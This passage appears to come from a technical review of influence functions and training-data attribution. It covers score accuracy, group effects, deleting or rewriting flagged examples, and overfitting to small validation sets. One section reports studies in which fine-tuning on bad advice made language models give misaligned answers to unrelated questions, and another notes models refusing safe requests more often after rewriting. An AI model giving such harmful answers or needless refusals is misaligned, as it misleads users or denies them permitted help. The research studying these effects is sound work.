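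In the MNIST experiments, AdamW-influence ranked examples from the last few steps almost perfectly, even at high learning rates. Nearly all of the remaining error came from estimating the change in the parameters, and very little from treating the validation loss as linear. The linear approximation caused large errors in the four-value example, but there the removed value was a quarter of the data.

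Deng and colleagues also derived a warning signal for individual scores. It sums the estimated nonlinear error at each step, using quantities the method already computes plus one Hessian-vector product per step. On MNIST, the signal had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error in the parameters, so a developer could use it to identify untrustworthy scores without retraining.

### Looking K steps ahead

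Predictions over fewer training steps are more accurate, so a developer can select data during training instead of scoring it once at the end. At each step, Deng and colleagues' procedure draws a batch of candidates, estimates how much each one would lower validation loss K steps later, and trains the model only on those with the largest estimated reductions. Increasing K captures later effects but accumulates more error.

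On MNIST, the best K tested was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. This fits the error analysis, because smaller steps allow accurate predictions further ahead.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on instructions from the Tulu 3 dataset, using 16 question-answering examples for validation. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and lower is better. These are the results on the full test set when the procedure kept half or 80% of the candidates:

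| Selection method | Half kept | 80% kept |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, scored after a full run | 2.15 | 2.18 |
| SGD formula, during training | 2.03 | 2.06 |
| AdamW formula, scored after a full run | 1.96 | 1.94 |
| AdamW formula, during training | 1.89 | 1.93 |

Matching the optimiser helped in both cases. Selecting during training helped when the procedure discarded half the data, but made almost no difference when it kept 80%. The comparison doesn't include random selection or training on all the data, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show how much any of them improves on ordinary fine-tuning. Selection during training depends on the model's state at each step, so it doesn't produce a fixed list of harmful examples to inspect.

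### Whole runs and short windows

Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC on language models learning arithmetic from scratch. Half the training data was web text and half was synthetic arithmetic in four formats. The models trained on multiplying and then adding, but the 200 test problems required adding and then multiplying. Each score applied to a block of 512 tokens.

Over a full run of 30,518 steps with the 86-million-parameter model, 44.7% of the blocks had infinite or undefined scores. Clipping the hypergradient whenever it grew too large made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Each LDS came from just 12 retraining runs, too few to distinguish it from zero, so these results don't establish that the finite scores predict retraining.

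Short stretches of training gave much better results. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of a 152-million-parameter model, trained each for 100 more steps, and scored only the blocks used in those steps. They then removed random sets of 1% of the blocks and retrained from the same checkpoint, 48 times for each window:

| Problems solved at the start, out of 200 | Median LDS |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
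| 17 | 0.86 |
| 89 | 0.99 |
| 174 | 0.99 |

Accuracy was lowest as the skill first appeared, when small changes in the data may have less regular effects. With the smaller model and 256 blocks per step, the LDS was 0.57 to 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. Batch size mattered too, but Lee and colleagues changed it together with the number of steps, so they couldn't separate the two effects.

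Block scores from the plain gradient dot product, computed at the start of six windows, had an LDS of −0.08 to 0.21, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC. The dot product scores didn't predict retraining, although they looked sensible for an arithmetic test, with arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful.

Even the accurate rankings applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks after changing the seed, batch size or optimiser, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was at most 0.09. The most extreme 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as they would by chance. Deleting the blocks ranked worst in one run would therefore probably have almost no benefit when retraining with a new seed.

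This result may not apply to every dataset. Blocks of synthetic arithmetic in the same format are nearly interchangeable, so much of a block's score may depend on when it appears in training. A mislabelled image, however, could do harm in every run. A developer can check by scoring the data with two seeds and looking only at examples that rank as harmful in both.

### Why group effects don't add up

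Most methods predict the effect of removing a group by adding up the predictions for its members. The sum can be wrong even when every individual prediction is exact. In the four-value example, removing the 1 raises validation loss by 2.00 and removing the 2 raises it by 1.22, a total of 3.22. Removing both raises it by 6.875, because once one low value is gone, the model depends more on the other. The influence formula predicts only 1.875 for the pair.

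Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, analysed this for models such as logistic regression. The leverage error described earlier for single examples gets worse as the group grows. For k copies of one example, the change in a prediction is approximately:

summed influence estimate / (1 − k · h)

Here h is the leverage of a single copy. If h is 0.01, the true effect of removing 10 copies is 1.11 times the estimate. The ratio rises to 2 for 50 copies and 10 for 90. The error is greatest when few of the remaining examples constrain the model in the same direction as the removed ones. For mixed groups, Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data where the estimate had the wrong sign.

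The estimates were more accurate on real data. The experiment used logistic regression on five datasets, with 1,700 groups removed from each, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. Many of the groups contained similar examples, which should make the estimates less accurate, but the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was still 0.89 to 0.99.

The estimates were usually too small, but not for groups whose removal lowered test loss, which are the groups a developer would want to delete. The formula can overstate the benefit of removing harmful data, as it did for the value 10 in the four-value example.

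Koh and colleagues also studied naturally occurring groups of training examples. In one dataset, hand-written rules had labelled texts about chemicals and diseases. A rule's influence depended more on how many texts it labelled than on how often it was right, partly because each rule gave only positive or only negative labels. Removing one rule's large group of texts therefore changed the balance between the classes, helping one at the expense of the other.

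The arithmetic experiments show how misleading individual scores can be for groups in a neural network. Starting from the checkpoint that solved 17 problems, Lee and colleagues deleted one format at a time and trained on the remaining blocks for eight epochs, with three seeds each. The table compares the results with how often each format appeared among the 5% most harmful blocks, relative to its share of the data:

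| Deleted format | Frequency among the most harmful blocks | Problems solved after deletion, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.4 times its share | 0 |
| Isolated facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176 | 2.2 times | 126 |
| Code | 1.4 times | 139 |
| Verbal descriptions | 1.2 times | 144 |
| Random blocks | not applicable | 148 |

Worked examples were heavily over-represented among the harmful blocks, yet the model couldn't learn the task without them. They were also over-represented among the most helpful blocks, by a factor of 2.6. Some worked examples strongly raised the loss and others strongly lowered it, and these effects largely cancelled in the average score. Worked examples were the only format that matched the test, which probably explains much of the damage from deleting them.

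Ranking the four formats by how often they appeared among the extreme scores gave the same order as ranking them by the damage from deleting them. These frequencies were also consistent across runs, although the rankings of individual blocks were not. Two orderings of four formats would match by chance one time in 24, so the match is suggestive at best. The result also means that a format with many harmful blocks may need closer inspection, but not wholesale deletion.

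### Whether high-scoring text has the expected property

Many people use influence scores to find the texts from which a model learned something. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this use with a controlled experiment:

1. Remove every sentence with a particular property from the training data, such as a grammatical construction or a fact.
2. Train one model on the full data and another on the filtered data.
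3. Keep only the test questions that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
4. Score the training sentences for those questions and check whether the top ten have the property.

For grammar, each question was a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by how much more they supported the correct version. These are the best results for a GPT-2-type model trained on 5.6 billion tokens:

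| Property | Top-ten sentences that had it |
|---|---|
| "There are few…" constructions | up to 86% |
| Rules for "which" and similar questions | up to 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | up to 30% |
| Facts | up to 35% |

A simple keyword search found sentences with reflexives every time. It did about as well as the best influence method on "which" questions and worse on the other properties. Among the influence methods, K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and plain gradient comparison was consistently the weakest.

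Most of the top-ranked sentences without the target construction were still related to it. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Such sentences may have influenced the model, so a low percentage doesn't prove the scores were wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues didn't remove the top-ranked sentences and retrain, which would have shown whether the scores were right.

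The matches were less obvious for facts. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two relevant names, such as Paris but not France, and only 19% mentioned both. About 22% of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these fragments mentioned a correct name, so they overlap with the other two groups. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to rescaling every gradient to unit length, which gives too much weight to a single name in a short text.

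They trained each model with only one seed, and they looked for texts that supported a correct answer, not for harmful ones. But the results suggest that the visible topic of a high-scoring text may have little to do with why it scored highly, so developers should be cautious when they read flagged examples to find out what is wrong with them.

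## Removing the flagged examples and retraining

A ranking of harmful examples is only useful if acting on it produces a better model. The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Set aside a validation set and a test set, and train the model on the remaining data.
2. Score every training example against the average validation loss.
3. Rank the examples from most to least harmful and choose a cut-off.
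4. Delete, correct or downweight the examples above the cut-off.
5. Retrain from the original starting point, preferably with several seeds.
6. Retrain in the same way after deleting equally many random examples.
7. Compare these models with the original on the test set.

Step 6 matters because deleting data can change a model's behaviour even when the data is chosen arbitrarily. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, deleted a random half of a fine-tuning dataset that contained bad financial advice. The rate of harmful answers fell from 18.7% to 13.9%, although the proportion of bad advice in the data stayed the same.

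Correcting a wrong label in step 4 keeps the rest of the example. Koh and Liang show that the influence formula also covers corrections, because a correction moves weight from the old version of the example to the new one. The predicted change in validation loss is the new version's score minus the old version's score, divided by n. In the four-value example, suppose a second measurement shows that the 10 should have been a 3. The score drops from +9 to −1.5, so the predicted change is −10.5/4, or about −2.6, compared with −2.25 for deletion. The actual changes are −1.09 for correction and −1.00 for deletion. Reducing the weight of the 10 to a fifth lowers the loss slightly more, by 1.125, but finding the best weight takes repeated retraining.

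### Choosing a cut-off

The simplest rule is to act on a fixed fraction of the training data. *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual version, which ranks examples by how much they harm performance on a clean reference set, then reviews or removes the worst q%. A larger q catches more wrong labels but also more correct ones. If 2% of 50,000 labels are wrong, deleting the worst 10% removes at least 4,000 correctly labelled examples, even with a perfect ranking.

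Nguyen and colleagues also found a way to make the ranking less noisy. In a set of film reviews, correctly labelled examples almost always helped others of the same class. Their effect on the other class was usually close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, so averaging over both classes mostly adds noise. They therefore score each example against each class separately and keep the most harmful score. With most scoring methods, this made the flagged examples more likely to be real errors, and accuracy fell less as q increased. But the rule could also flag a correct example that helps its own class and harms a similar one, as Chen and colleagues saw with 4s and 9s in MNIST.

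Another rule is to delete every example with a positive score, since each deletion should lower validation loss. But without a penalty on the parameters, the scores add up to zero, so this rule would usually delete examples even from a perfect dataset. Many scores are also too close to zero for their signs to be reliable. At the 13% error rate that Chen and colleagues measured for influence functions, the scores of 6,500 images in a training set of 50,000 would have the wrong sign. Deleting thousands of examples together also has effects that individual scores don't predict. Zero makes more sense as a lower limit for deletion, so that the developer never deletes an example that is predicted to help.

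With human review, the cut-off depends on how much time the reviewers have. In the spam experiment, Koh and Liang simulated a reviewer who worked down the ranking, corrected the flipped labels and left the other emails unchanged. A false alarm takes a little of the reviewer's time but doesn't remove a useful example. Following the ranking took fewer checks than going through the emails at random, but the ranking used self-influence, so the result doesn't show that validation-based scores would do as well. A reviewer can work in batches and stop when a batch contains hardly more errors than a random sample would. Review helps only if the reviewer can recognise the problem by looking at the example.

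### Deleting wrong labels from image datasets

Chen and colleagues tested automatic deletion by giving either half or 80% of the training images random wrong labels. They scored the images with HYDRA or influence functions, deleted the worst-scoring half or 80% to match, and retrained. The table gives the final accuracy:

| Dataset | Wrong labels | No filtering | Influence functions | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
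| MNIST | 80% | 72.93% | 90.07% | 98.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 80% | 78.52% | 63.20% | 86.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 31.36% | 42.12% | 72.01% |
| MNIST | 50% | 94.65% | 93.83% | 98.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50% | 87.44% | 76.70% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 68.91% | 58.34% | 75.06% |

Filtering with HYDRA more than doubled accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 80% of the labels wrong, but on Fashion-MNIST with 50% wrong it was no better than leaving the data alone. There was little to gain on Fashion-MNIST, because the wrong labels had lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points from the 89.99% the same network reached with the original labels. Filtering with influence functions lowered accuracy in four of the six tests.

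All six tests used the true noise rate to delete as many images as there were wrong labels, but a developer wouldn't normally know that rate. With this cut-off, each wrong label the ranking misses leads to the deletion of one correctly labelled image. The noise rates were also extreme, and the comparison doesn't include random deletion. HYDRA's two MNIST results are identical, even though one model trained on about 10,000 images and the other on 25,000. This may be a coincidence or a copying error.

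In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues didn't need to know the noise rate. They recorded whether each training image helped or harmed each of 1,000 validation images, then clustered the training images in each class by these patterns. With half the labels wrong, the clusters from HYDRA's scores overlapped with the correctly and wrongly labelled groups by about 97% on MNIST and 78% on Fashion-MNIST. With influence functions, the overlap was 67% to 72% on MNIST and 33% to 41% on Fashion-MNIST. The method might work less well when only a few labels are wrong, because there is no large second group to find.

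Hara and colleagues' test was closer to ordinary data cleaning. They used SGD-influence to find the most harmful images in the standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets, then deleted them and retrained, and test error fell on both datasets. So deletion can help even when no one has deliberately corrupted the labels, although a good dataset has less room for improvement than one with 80% wrong labels.

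### Wrong labels in language-model fine-tuning

Vitel and Chhabra ran a similar test on four language models, using eight tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. For each task they took up to 4,500 training examples, 500 validation examples and 500 test examples. They flipped 20% of the training labels, fine-tuned a model, deleted the 30% of examples ranked most harmful and fine-tuned again, with ten seeds per setting. With 4,500 training examples, even a perfect ranking would lead to deleting 450 correctly labeled examples along with all 900 mislabeled ones.

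The results depended on the model and on which layers the gradients came from. For Mistral 7B, filtering with the best layers gave 10% to 15% higher accuracy than filtering with the worst. For Llama-3.2 1B, no combination of layers and scoring method beat deleting a random 30% of the training examples, even when the filtering removed many mislabeled ones. Mislabeled examples were concentrated at both ends of Llama's ranking, including the end for especially helpful examples.

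Vitel and Chhabra also checked whether the share of wrong labels found predicts accuracy after retraining. With averaged scores, the rank correlation was between 0.4 and 0.7, depending on the model and method. Finding more wrong labels usually leads to a better model, but a developer who compares methods only by how many wrong labels they find could still choose the wrong one.

### Deleting bad advice

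Recent work on language models has moved from wrong labels to unwanted behaviour. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad data starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked whether some examples of bad advice contribute more to this than others. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and did the same with bad advice about cars and education. Another language model judged the answers to 44 questions. Their scores used a measure based on these judgements instead of validation loss, so a harmful example was one that made the answers more misaligned.

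A model trained on all the career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Deleting a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate. Deleting the most harmful 20% lowered it to about 40%, and deleting the least harmful 20% raised it to almost 55%. Each result came from 12 retraining runs. The same questions were used to score the examples and to test the models, but scoring with only half of the questions gave similar results.

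Paulo and colleagues also divided the training data into tenths by score and trained a separate model on each. Compared with training on a random tenth, the misalignment rate was about 20 points higher with the tenth scored most harmful and about 20 points lower with the tenth scored least harmful. The rates for the other tenths mostly followed the ranking, which is good evidence that the scores can order whole groups of examples.

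Deletion was still a weak remedy, since 40% of answers remained misaligned. Anyone who knew the dataset consisted of bad advice would discard all of it. The rankings also varied between models, and for career and education advice some pairs of models had negatively correlated scores. Scores from different seeds of the same model were much more consistent, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, by contrast, rankings from different runs had almost nothing in common.

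Rosser and Lee tested a more practical case, in which the bad data is mixed with good data. They combined 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, then deleted the 6,000 examples that each method ranked worst:

| Method | Bad advice among the deleted examples | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | not applicable | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
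| EK-FAC influence | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation comparison | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0.0% |

The judge was a language model that rated each example against a description of the behaviour. The probe was a simple classifier that used a model's internal activations. The activation comparison selected examples on which fine-tuning had changed the activations in the same way as on the test questions. This comparison found slightly less of the bad advice than EK-FAC but left only half as much misalignment, so the number of bad examples found is again an imperfect guide to how much misalignment remains.

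EK-FAC did better when Paulo and colleagues tested it on a similar mixture. They compared it with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers. WildGuard separated good advice from bad almost perfectly. EK-FAC separated them less well, but filtering with it changed the misalignment rate at least as much. The choice of target may explain why this result differs from Rosser and Lee's. Paulo and colleagues contrasted aligned and misaligned answers to the same question, which cancels out features that all answers share, such as being written in English.

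Rosser and Lee also tried to remove seven broader behaviours that a model showed after fine-tuning on 25,000 varied examples. These included presenting both sides of an argument, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They deleted the 10% or 25% of examples that each method ranked as most responsible. Except for refusal, this generally worked no better than deleting examples at random, whichever method they used. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", but deleting the top-ranked 10% didn't make the model use such wording less.

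Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also produced many of these behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them before fine-tuning, and that almost any chat data brings them out. If so, a better ranking of the fine-tuning data wouldn't help, because the responsible examples are in the earlier training data.

### Rewriting instead of deleting

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared ways of changing training examples so that models abstain, meaning decline to answer, when a question has no reliable answer. They scored 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their effect on 300 examples of appropriate abstention, then selected the 1,600 most helpful and the 1,600 most harmful. They deleted each group, doubled its weight, or kept its questions and replaced the answers with short refusals.

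Deletion and doubling had weak, inconsistent effects on four models, and sometimes moved abstention in the wrong direction. These are the interventions that influence scores are supposed to predict, so this is evidence against using the scores for deletion here. Rewriting worked much better. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained:

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Most helpful rewritten | Most harmful rewritten |
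|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting examples helped at both ends of the ranking, probably because both ends contained many questions that are hard or impossible to answer. On OLMo2-1B, ignoring the sign of the scores when selecting examples also worked well. The scores seem to have been useful for finding examples relevant to abstention, but unreliable for deciding which ones to remove.

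The models also declined more questions that they could have answered. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the most harmful examples, the share of OLMo2-7B's abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77% to 68%. The problem was larger when they applied the method to refusing dangerous requests. Rewriting the most helpful examples raised the model's score on one set of harmful prompts from 0.79 to 0.88, but lowered its score on XSTest, which tests for needless refusals of safe requests, from 0.52 to 0.25.

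### Cheaper baselines

Training loss did worse than self-influence in the spam experiment, and Paulo and colleagues found that neither loss nor length predicted well which bad advice caused misalignment. When Luo and colleagues used loss to choose examples for rewriting, the effect was also smaller than with influence scores. Comparing gradients without the Hessian was only slightly worse than EK-FAC in Paulo and colleagues' deletion tests, and it was much faster.

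Text similarity needs more testing, because none of the papers led by Paulo, Luo, or Rosser and Lee compares influence scores with a simple search for training texts that resemble known failures. Sindlinger and colleagues' keyword search matched or beat the best influence method on two of their grammar tests, so developers should try a search before computing gradients.

If someone can describe the problem in words, a language-model judge or a probe may be the better choice. In Rosser and Lee's experiments, the judge was the most expensive scoring method, followed by EK-FAC, which took about two hours on eight H200 processors. The probe was much cheaper than the judge. Retraining cost more than any of them, so a cheap scoring method may not save money if it leads to several failed retraining runs.

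Influence scores are most likely to be worth computing when no one can say what is wrong with the data. In Paulo and colleagues' main experiment, every example was bad advice, so labelling examples as good or bad couldn't separate them. A language model rated the examples for wrongness, overconfidence and other qualities. The most harmful examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but selecting data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence. Scores can also be worth computing when an expert whose time is expensive will review every flagged example.

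### How rare but correct examples get deleted

Koh and Liang's hospital data shows what can go wrong with automatic deletion. The four children left in the training set had influence scores 30 to 40 times as large as those of the other patients, so the scores pointed directly to the source of the model's errors on children. The model's coefficients did not point to it as directly, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked a patient as a child.

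But a rule that deletes the most harmful records would have removed the three readmitted children, whose records were correct. This might even have lowered validation loss, because 21 of the 24 children in the original data were not readmitted. The model would then have had no examples of children being readmitted, which is what it needs to predict. The better remedy was to add more records of children.

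Chen and colleagues show an unusual CIFAR-10 photograph of a deer that was about three standard deviations more harmful than the average image. Its label was correct and the network predicted it with 97% confidence, so a filter that removes high-loss examples would have kept it. An oddly shaped 8 in MNIST was helpful. Deleting it should raise the total loss on the 10,000 test images by 0.48, and about a fifth of that increase comes from a single test 8 that the network misclassified as a 3. With a different set of test images, the same training example might have looked useless or harmful.

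Examples from a rare group are especially likely to be wrongly flagged if the validation set contains none of its members, because they are then scored only by their effect on other groups. A group that makes up one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of being absent from a random validation set of 500 patients. Before deleting examples, a developer should count how many from each known group would remain, and have someone check the labels of flagged examples from small groups. If the labels are correct, collecting similar examples is usually safer than deleting the few that exist.

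## Overfitting to a small validation set

Deleting flagged examples makes the training set fit the validation set better. Up to a point, this also improves the model's performance on new data. Past that point, the developer is fitting random quirks of the validation sample, and more accurate scores don't prevent this overfitting.

### Why clean data contains harmful examples

Each influence score is the dot product of one training gradient with a vector that all the examples share. Without a penalty on the parameters, the training gradients add up to zero at the optimum, so the scores do too. Even a dataset without errors therefore contains harmful examples, unless every score is zero. Damping, approximating or omitting the inverse Hessian changes only the shared vector, so the scores still add up to zero.

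A zero cut-off is therefore already aggressive. If the scores are spread symmetrically around zero, it deletes half the training set.

A penalty on the parameters moves the average score away from zero, but this doesn't make zero a better cut-off. If the penalty is ½λ‖θ‖², the average score is λ∇V(θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹θ̂. Adding weight to every example is equivalent to weakening the penalty, so a positive average means only that a stronger penalty would lower validation loss.

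Deleting the harmful examples and retraining makes other examples look harmful, because the scores at the new optimum also sum to zero. In the four-value example, removing the 10 leaves the training values 1, 2 and 3, with θ = 2. The validation values are still 2 and 3, so the validation gradient is now −0.5. The new scores for the training values 1, 2 and 3 are +0.5, 0 and −0.5, so the 1, which looked helpful before, now looks harmful.

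Suppose the validation values came from a population with a mean of 2. The population loss is the expected loss on a new value, and it exceeds its minimum by ½(θ − 2)²:

| Training values | θ | Validation loss | Excess population loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | 4 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 2.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Removing the 10 improved the model. Removing the 1 halves the validation loss again, but only because the two validation values happen to average 2.5, and the model gets worse on new data. At θ = 2.5 the validation gradient is zero, so all the scores are zero and the procedure stops at the best fit to the validation set.

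### Sampling noise in the scores

The score of a training example z is the average of its scores on the m validation examples. If the developer drew those examples independently from the population, the standard error of this average is the standard deviation of the m scores divided by √m. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many validation examples.

The errors in different scores are related. Write the validation gradient as g + e, where g is the gradient of the population loss and e is the error from having only m examples. With a = H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂), the score is:

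−gᵀa − eᵀa

The vector a differs between training examples, but e is the same for all of them. Deleting the highest-scoring examples favours those for which −eᵀa is large, so their errors all push the parameters in the same direction. The sum of these errors grows roughly in proportion to the number of deletions k, whereas the errors from random deletions would partly cancel and their sum would grow roughly as √k.

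A simple model gives the share of scores with the wrong sign. Suppose the true scores of the training examples follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and the sampling noise is normal and independent of them. Let r be the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the true scores. The share is then arctan(r)/π, which is 40% when r = 3, 25% when r = 1 and 10% when r = 1/3. Each reduction, from 40% to 25% and from 25% to 10%, takes nine times as many validation examples.

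The top of the ranking is more reliable than these averages suggest. Under the same model, a score k standard deviations above zero has the wrong sign with probability Φ(−k/r), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For a score two standard deviations above zero, this probability is 2% when r = 1 and 25% when r = 3.

The independence assumption is reasonable for a model with many parameters. In a model with one parameter, the validation gradient is a single number and all the signs depend on its sign, so sampling error makes them either all right or all wrong.

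### Why test loss turns up while validation loss falls

As the cut-off loosens, each further deletion has a positive measured score, so validation loss usually keeps falling. To see what happens to the population loss, suppose that it has the same curvature as the validation loss and differs only in where its minimum lies. Suppose also that deletions move the parameters in a straight line towards the validation minimum, and that after adjusting for curvature, the sampling error is at right angles to the true gradient. If the spread of the training gradients also matches the Hessian, the ratio r from the previous model determines the result. The population loss is lowest after a fraction 1/(1 + r²) of the distance:

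| Noise ratio r | Wrong signs | Best stopping point | Population loss at the validation minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 10% | 90% of the way | 89% of the possible improvement |
| 1 | 25% | 50% of the way | no improvement |
| 3 | 40% | 10% of the way | worse by 8 times the possible improvement |

Test loss estimates the population loss, so it falls at first and then rises, while validation loss keeps falling. With r = 3, a developer who watches only validation loss goes past the point of lowest test loss almost immediately. The danger is greater than this calculation suggests, because it ignores the harm from training on fewer examples.

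### Choosing instruction-tuning data

Instruction tuning fine-tunes a language model on instructions paired with answers. Developers often have a large pool of such data but only a few examples of the task they care about. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi et al., 2024) selected training data from about 270,000 instructions using validation sets of only 285 examples for MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), 69 for BBH (reasoning problems) and 9 for TydiQA (questions in nine languages).

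LESS first fine-tunes a model on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs. At each of the four checkpoints, it compares the update Adam would make for each training example with the average validation gradient for each subtask, such as one MMLU subject. It uses cosine similarity because plain dot products favour short answers. LESS scores each training example by the subtask it helps most and keeps the highest-scoring 5% of the pool.

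| Model | Task | All data | Random 5% | LESS 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 51.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | TydiQA | 54.0 | 52.7 | 56.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | BBH | 43.2 | 38.9 | 41.5 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 60.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-7B | TydiQA | 57.7 | 56.9 | 60.3 |
| Mistral-7B | BBH | 53.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 |

When a third model, Llama-2-13B, is included, LESS beat random selection in all nine comparisons and beat training on everything in five. Nine validation examples were evidently enough to be useful on TydiQA, probably because the pool mixed very different kinds of task, so finding the relevant kind didn't require precise scores. Finding a few harmful examples among thousands of similar ones is harder. Xia and colleagues also found that training directly on the validation examples did much worse than using them to select training data. They leave the best cut-off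 as an open question and warn that lower validation loss doesn't always bring higher accuracy in instruction tuning.

Engstrom and colleagues used the same pool and task examples to test metagradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the dataset by following exact hypergradients from REPLAY. Each of the 270,679 training examples has a count, the number of copies in the training set. The procedure for fine-tuning Gemma-2B was:

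1. Start with a random selection of the data and train the model.
2. Compute how the validation loss would change if each example had slightly more weight at one step near the end of training.
3. Choose a random fifth of the counts. Raise a count by one if extra weight would lower validation loss, and reduce it by one, but never below zero, if extra weight would raise it.
4. Train again on the new dataset and repeat.

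They split the task examples into two sets. They used the first, with 57 examples for MMLU and 23 for BBH, to compute the hypergradients, so it is the validation set in the sense used here, though they call it the target set. They used the second, which can be called the selection set, to choose the number of steps and other settings. It had 228 examples for MMLU and 46 for BBH. They left out TydiQA because it had too few examples to split.

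| Task | All data | LESS | Metagradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 41.2% | 41.8% | 42.5% |
| BBH | 35.2% | 35.2% | 36.7% |

The 1.5-point gain on BBH is much less certain than the MMLU result, because the BBH test has only 920 questions and the MMLU test has 18,721. With 920 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

The loss on the selection set also fell, so the procedure learned something general. But the gap between the two losses widened with more steps, and Engstrom and colleagues found that overfitting depended on the number of steps. They say this is unsurprising, since they fitted 270,679 counts to a handful of examples.

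Their other data-selection experiment used far more validation data. It used DataComp, a benchmark in which competitors select training data for a fixed model. Roughly 10 million of the original 12.8 million captioned images were available, because some links were broken. They built separate validation and selection sets for 27 of the 38 test tasks, many with tens of thousands of examples. The selected data beat the previous best entry by about as much as that entry beat random data. This shows that large searches over training data can generalise, but the models and tasks differ too much from those in the instruction-tuning experiment to isolate the effect of validation-set size.

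A smaller experiment in *On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem* (2022) gave a weight to each of 2,000 training images, with 1,000 images for validation and 1,000 for testing. Test loss rose at one of the larger numbers of optimisation steps. The result supports stopping early, but it doesn't distinguish overfitting by the example weights from overfitting by the network.

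### How much does validation-set size matter?

*Optimsyn* (2026), which uses influence scores to guide the generation of synthetic training data, tests this most directly. It varies the number of medical exam questions in the validation set from 100 to 1,273 and concludes that the method is not overly sensitive to the number, provided the questions are diverse. However, the questions came from the test split of MedQA, one of the benchmarks in its evaluation. Using the same questions for the influence scores and the final test can hide overfitting. The task is also coarse, since the scores steer the general style of the data.

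In *Train on Validation (ToV)*, Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025) kept the validation set at 1,024 examples but handled sampling noise more carefully by repeating each experiment ten times with new training, validation and test sets. Their results therefore average over different validation sets. Each test set had 10,000 examples.

Jain and colleagues use the fact that a small training step on example z changes validation loss by about as much as a step of the same size on the validation set changes the loss on z. Both changes are approximately the step size times the dot product of the two gradients. Their method therefore trains a model on a random part of the pool, fine-tunes it briefly on the validation set, and measures how much the loss on each remaining training example changes. It doesn't need to compute a separate gradient for each training example. They also prove that, in a variant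 that carries the effect of the validation steps forward through training, the score approaches the classical influence formula if training converges to a strict minimum.

The experiments fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on up to 8,192 examples selected from a pool of 36,864. The selected data gave lower test loss than random data in general, and lower test loss than LESS in four of five settings. Selection helped slightly even when the pool and the validation set came from the same source, where random selection should do well. The experiments only tested selecting the most helpful examples, so they don't establish how many harmful ones a developer can safely delete.

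### Selections that are too narrow

Choosing only the best-scoring examples can fail even when the scores accurately reflect the validation set. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) selects 1,000 fine-tuning examples from a pool that includes GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and Dolly, a set of general instructions. In all three runs, ranking by influence selected only GSM8K problems, most with prompts between 30 and 66 tokens long. The resulting model had the lowest training loss of all the methods but also the lowest test accuracy, solving 26.3% of the GSM8K test problems, compared with 38.9% after random selection.

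Selecting examples within separate strata of the data, instead of from one overall ranking, restored a large margin over random selection. The scores were the same, so this failure seems to come mainly from choosing examples that are too similar. More validation data might not have prevented it.

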